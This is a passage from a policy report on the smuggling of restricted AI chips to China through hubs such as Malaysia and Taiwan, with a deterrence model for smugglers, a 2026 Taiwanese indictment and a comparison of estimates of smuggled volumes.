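The rule could have a large effect in Malaysia, where Chinese customers may account for about half of data-centre capacity. It may have contributed to the financing delays there in November, but the Megaspeed investigation became a political issue in the same weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. A Malaysian operator with large Chinese customers may have to choose between keeping them and getting new chips.

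## National and US enforcement compared

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can examine a Malaysian buyer before a sale, but only Malaysian officers can open a crate at Kuala Lumpur's airport. In the nuclear trade, national governments both examined buyers and inspected shipments. For AI chips, the United States writes the rules, and officials in the hub country decide how much to help enforce them.

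| | The hub's own authorities | US authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority in the hub | Full, within local law | US law covers the chips, but officers need local consent to act |
| Information | Customs declarations, company registers, local bank records | Suppliers' files, licence applications, dollar payments, intelligence |
| Staff on the spot | Customs officers and police | One export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia in 2025 |
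| Cost | Inspections, and lost trade if buyers go elsewhere | A small enforcement budget, with much of the burden on suppliers and foreign buyers |
| Power to punish | Seizure, fines and prison, if a local offence exists | Prison for people the US can arrest, fines on suppliers, no more chips for listed companies |

Local investigative powers are of little use when no local law covers the conduct. Malaysian police could question SCOPE's staff and read its shipping records, but they found no law that its exports had broken. For chip diversion, the United States could charge an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison, but it had no right to enter the warehouse abroad.

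Companies hold much of the information the US government could use to learn about a sale, and they have reasons not to ask too many questions. Grunewald and Fist (2025) point out in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that exporters face criminal penalties under US law only for wilful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share their licence refusals with one another, but Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE are not members.

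The staffing figures come from the same paper, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in June 2025. BIS then had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. In May 2024 it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. A hub's customs service has far more people, but most of them are searching for other goods, such as drugs.

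BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, while Grunewald and Fist estimate that three reported smuggling cases made about $140 million in profit. A hub lacks motive more than money, because it pays for the inspections and risks losing lawful business while most of the benefit goes to the United States. The Gulf states had more motive in the Khan case, because they had their own reasons to worry about a bomb in Iran.

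Neither national nor US enforcement has punished many people in the hubs. Khan's suppliers served little time after their verdicts, and most of the 17 defendants in the US chip cases were within reach of US police. Singapore's fraud charges are the main exception, but nobody has yet stood trial on them.

### The smuggler's calculation

A simple model helps explain why smuggling continues and where it goes. Its inputs below are illustrative, apart from the reported resale prices.

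Suppose a smuggler pays c for some servers and resells them at a markup m, so that m = 0.5 means a price 50 percent above cost. With probability p, officers seize the goods and he loses c. Otherwise he earns mc. His expected profit is (1 − p)mc − pc, which is positive while

p < m / (1 + m).

With a markup of 50 percent, smuggling pays as long as the chance of capture is below 33 percent. Now add a penalty worth f times the cost of the goods. Capture then costs him (1 + f)c, and the limit falls to

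p < m / (1 + m + f).

If the penalty equals the cost of the goods (f = 1), the limit is 20 percent.

| Markup | No penalty | Penalty equal to cost | Penalty of three times cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Reported markups cover this whole range. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker's $180 million of hardware reportedly sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent. Another's cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million, slightly more than double. Premiums seem to have been lower in 2024, when Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips did not cost much more than legal ones in the United States. By July 2026 the Financial Times was reporting that black-market prices had doubled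 in a few months, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Legal prices were rising too, so the markup was not necessarily 100 percent.

If many smugglers compete, they should bid the price down until the markup barely covers their risks and expenses. The small premiums of 2024 therefore suggest that sellers thought they were unlikely to be caught.

In the model, smugglers are caught before delivery, but most US cases began after the servers had gone. A smuggler who is caught later has already made his profit and loses only the penalty. If q is the chance of being caught later, smuggling pays while q < m/f, where m is the markup and f is the penalty, both as fractions of the cost of the goods. With a markup of 50 percent and a penalty equal to the cost of the goods, smuggling pays as long as the chance of being caught is below 50 percent, compared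 with 20 percent if officers also seize the servers. Prison and confiscation of the profits would change the result, but only for people the authorities can reach.

Smugglers can also choose their hub. With m still 0.5 and f still 1, a $10 million shipment has an expected profit of $2.5 million through a hub with a 10 percent chance of capture and $0.5 million through one with an 18 percent chance, so the smuggler uses the first. If the first hub's government raises its capture rate to 25 percent, the same shipment loses an average of $1.25 million there, and the smuggler switches to the second hub, where he still expects to make $0.5 million. The first government has then spent money on inspections without stopping the trade. Smuggling becomes unprofitable only when the capture rate is above 20 percent in every hub the smuggler can use.

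Smugglers need time and new contacts to move to another hub, but not much money. Grunewald and Fist say a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and can be ready within hours or days. Iranian buyers shifted many of their orders from Dubai to Malaysia in about a year. The US licence rule for five countries reduces this problem by covering several hubs at once, though smugglers can still look for a hub in a country the rule doesn't cover.

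Two checks in the same hub can deter a smuggler even if neither would do so alone. Suppose a supplier's inspection catches 10 percent of false orders and customs catches 15 percent of the shipments that get past it. The chance of getting through both is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the combined capture rate is 23.5 percent, which exceeds the smuggler's 20 percent limit in this example. The calculation requires the checks to be independent. If customs officers simply accept the end-user statement that fooled the supplier, their check adds almost nothing.

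### Taiwan's indictment of August 2026

A case in Taiwan shows both kinds of check at work. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, one of the most powerful models barred from China. Eight are charged over the export of the servers, and the ninth is accused in a related case of siphoning money from a distributor, according to Taipei Times (2026). The eight include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two at Super Micro's. No court has tried the allegations.

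Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server seller, allegedly got onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers in order to resell. In a statement to Super Micro dated 8 September 2025, it named itself as the end user and Taiwan as the place of installation. Two days later, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro inspected the data centre where the 130 servers were to go. *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, says the site did not have enough power for them and that there was a price quotation in place of a lease. Prosecutors say some of the inspectors knew this and hid it from their colleagues. An Nvidia manager allegedly told his superiors that the checks were complete.

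Flying Tiger received all 130 servers and moved 74 of them on between January and April 2026. Sixteen went straight from Taiwan to China, 50 went through Indonesia, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong. The remaining 56 never left Taiwan. When a customs broker tried to send them to Japan, officers noticed something odd and asked for a Taiwanese permit for strategic high-tech goods. UDN reports that he applied for one with false product information assembled from pages of Super Micro's website.

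Luck also played a part. UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億* says the coast guard came across the false export papers while investigating drug smuggling. Super Micro told the Associated Press, in *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), that its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees. Both accounts could be true, since investigators arrested the exporters in May and the Super Micro staff at the end of June.

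Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that the main charges are breach of trust and forgery. Taiwan's prosecutors, like Singapore's, are treating the suppliers as victims of deception and do not need to prove a breach of US export law. The penalties are lower than in a US case, and prosecutors want the five-year maximum for four defendants. But Taiwan was able to arrest nearly everyone it accused, search the companies and hold the goods. One suspect, the head of Flying Tiger, remains at large.

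Prosecutors say the resale of the 74 servers brought in $21,205,531, or about $287,000 each. Focus Taiwan calls this proceeds, while the Chinese-language report *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) calls it profit. Profit is more likely, because $287,000 would be a very low black-market price for a B300 server. Megaspeed recorded about $244,000 each for servers with the much older H100.

If so, losing the last shipment could have wiped out everything the scheme had earned. The venture would have lost money overall if each of the 56 stopped servers had cost more than about $379,000 ($21.2 million divided by 56). However, Flying Tiger may not have borne the loss. A distributor had allegedly advanced money for the purchase, and 王 reports that prosecutors said the payments came from Chinese companies. A smuggler who uses the customer's money has less to lose from a seizure than the model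 assumes.

Taiwan also has more reason than Malaysia to act on Washington's concerns, since it makes most of the chips and servers. Legal observers quoted in *輝達晶片高階AI伺服器遭偽報出口中國！ 3業者遭基檢聲押禁見* (林, 2026) saw the first arrests as a way to show that Taiwan was a trustworthy supply-chain partner.

### How many chips reach China

No government has published a count of smuggled chips. Independent estimates draw on known cases and market evidence, and must include a guess at how much smuggling has gone undetected.

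Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips smuggled to China, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Their model covers small purchases by shell companies and larger ones by front companies that pose as cloud providers.

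Epoch AI extended this work to the end of 2025 and expressed the total in H100-equivalents, which count a more powerful chip as several H100s. Its central estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central figure, smuggled chips would be about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI arrived at the number in two ways:

- It listed alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the result for undetected cases. This gave about 530,000.
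- It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for sales that bypass them. This gave about 700,000.

The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervals are wide and the detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of diverted chips, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based this estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 smuggled chips have been found, the total would be 800,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, but 250,000 at 80 percent.

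The known cases are also uncertain. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but only about 30,000 without Super Micro and Megaspeed. The Super Micro entry counts all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases, although prosecutors specify only $510 million that went to China. Epoch AI's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion because the indictment also says that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. The Megaspeed entry is the difference between at least 136,000 processors the company imported and about 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 are in China, and prosecutors have charged no one at Megaspeed.

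Estimates that run into 2026 are harder to assess. The Institute for Progress assumed that smugglers would take 4 percent of planned US chip production that year, about 276,000 chips, according to Expansión. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, said in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, but it has not published its method. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the 1.5 gigawatts into 1.5 million B200 chips or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by the power rating of the chip alone. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the server, the number would be lower, about 1.1 million H100s at one megawatt per 95 H100 servers.

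| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, as cited by Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 276,000 chips (an assumption) | None reported |
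| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None reported |

Nvidia says the problem is tiny. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases covered less than half of one percent of controlled products (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). That figure leaves out undetected diversion, and even a small percentage can be many chips. Nvidia says tens of millions of its processors are in service in approved countries, and half a percent of 20 million is 100,000.

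Trade records support much smaller figures. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* says these amounts are a minimum, because C4ADS counted only transactions whose records named the chips.

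Known seizures are small compared with any of the larger estimates of smuggling. Malaysian customs took 102 servers and Taiwan kept 56, which would be about 1,260 chips if each server held eight. The more than $50 million in products and cash that the US government seized in Operation Gatekeeper would add perhaps 1,600 chips, even if it were all hardware. Epoch AI estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, with a range from 110,000 to 751,000. Known seizures therefore equal about 1 percent of the central estimate for the year and less than 3 percent of the low one. The seizures and the estimate don't cover exactly the same period, and the comparison leaves out secret seizures and orders that suppliers refused. Still, a capture rate near 1 percent is far below every limit in the model.

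Later detection is much more common, if Epoch AI's guess of 25 percent is roughly right. If smugglers earn a 50 percent markup and are penalized for a quarter of shipments, each penalty would have to exceed twice the cost of the goods to make smuggling unprofitable. Many of the people responsible for detected shipments are abroad and face no penalty.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Khan's network divided its work among about half a dozen main workshops, and many more firms supplied metal and machines. AI chips have one dominant supplier, Nvidia. Grunewald and Fist put its market share at 80 to 95 percent and say all the evidence of smuggling up to June 2025 concerned its chips. This makes unilateral control more practical than it was for centrifuge parts, because Washington can pressure one American company. But Nvidia has limited knowledge of where its chips go, since server makers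 and several layers of distributors may handle a chip before anyone uses it.

A centrifuge plant is also easier to disable by stopping a few parts. Libya received large numbers of components but no rotors for its 10,000 advanced centrifuges, and without rotors the rest could not enrich uranium. An AI server works as soon as it is plugged in, so stopping one shipment in ten reduces the buyer's supply by about a tenth without making the rest less useful. But a chip control that misses some shipments may still slow the buyer down, while a nuclear control can fail completely if one full set of parts gets through.

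The buyers differ even more in wealth. A Swiss court traced 25.6 million francs in payments to the Tinners, who were among Khan's most important suppliers. Company-1 allegedly spent $2.5 billion on servers in two years. China can also retaliate, and BIS reportedly held back more than 100 listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Libya had no comparable influence over Washington. China also has its own chip industry, and Huawei said its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

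The two cases differ most in how other governments view the buyer. Almost every state has promised not to spread nuclear weapons, and Resolution 1540 requires all UN members to control the related goods. No treaty bars China from having advanced AI chips. The United States allows some H200 sales to China and takes a 25 percent cut. A Malaysian minister can reasonably ask why his customs officers should stop a product that Washington sells to the same country on its own terms. The US answers that the newest chips are more dangerous than the H200, but other governments may disagree about how much more dangerous they are.

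Reselling controlled chips is also legal in China, according to Epoch AI. Beijing discourages companies from buying American chips because it wants them to use domestic ones, but Tom's Hardware reports that officials often overlook grey-market imports. Authorities elsewhere therefore have to stop the chips before they enter China.

Enforcers have one advantage with chips that they lack with aluminium tubes, because a chip is a computer and could be made to report its location. Grunewald and Fist propose software that would let an owner prove that a chip is outside China, and BIS could make this proof a condition of a licence. In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, used Nvidia's monitoring software to find 32 B300 chips on the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, and Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not yet released the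 location tool it was developing. Smugglers could keep their servers off the internet, but a chip's failure to report would at least give inspectors a reason to visit.

### Multilateral or unilateral controls

C4ADS recommends closer international cooperation and more checks on end users after a sale, according to Diario TI. The model supports this, because a smuggler can avoid one strict hub but cannot avoid many. Making diversion an offence under local law would also make it easier to hold goods, obtain records and extradite suspects. Singapore already draws on internationally agreed control lists but declines to enforce unilateral ones.

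Defenders of US action can reply that the multilateral system did not stop Khan. Germany belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, yet some of his most important suppliers were German. The group added its catch-all provision only after the network had collapsed. A multilateral regime for chips would be harder to agree on, because a consensus rule gives every member a veto. China participates in the Nuclear Suppliers Group but would be very unlikely to agree to a similar regime aimed at itself. Even without China, the members would have to agree that there is a threat, and many hubs do not see one.

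Grunewald and Fist focus on what the United States can do with its existing powers. They want exporters to notify BIS of every sale, re-export and change of owner, and they propose rewards for whistleblowers and a larger BIS budget. They also note that BIS can extend its controls to countries that smugglers use, as it did in November 2026. These measures need no treaty, and having a single supplier makes them more feasible for chips than they would have been for centrifuges. The cost is modest compared with the trade, since the $313 million budget the White House requested for BIS for 2026 is about an eighth of what Company-1 allegedly spent.

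But unilateral enforcement depends on one government's priorities. BIS added no entities to the Entity List for more than a year, and hubs had no agreed standard of their own to apply in the meantime. When Washington changes a rule to suit its trade talks with Beijing, hubs become harder to persuade that the rule is about security.

Another objection, which applies to both approaches, is that the restrictions help Chinese competitors grow, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting US leadership, and recommends targeted restrictions alongside investment in American innovation. If Wessner is right, enforcement can delay China by a few years at most, and a multilateral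 regime that takes that long to negotiate would arrive too late. Supporters of controls can answer that demand has not shifted as fast as Huang's warning implies. Chinese companies were still training their models on advanced Nvidia chips in November 2026, an analyst at the research firm Omdia told the news agency AFP in a report carried by The Korea Times.

Although Taiwan and Singapore have not adopted US export law, both are prosecuting people for lying to suppliers who asked questions because of that law. This approach works without a treaty, but it needs evidence from the supplier's side, which Singapore says it has struggled to get in the case of Super Micro. BIS could also send a hub's customs service the details of licensed shipments as they leave. UAE officials asked for something similar in 2007, and Malaysia's 2026 request for a list of importers had much the same purpose. ChinaTalk,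 a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, also argues for better information from cloud companies. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it rents abroad, and names remote access and smuggling as the main reasons nobody can give a precise figure.
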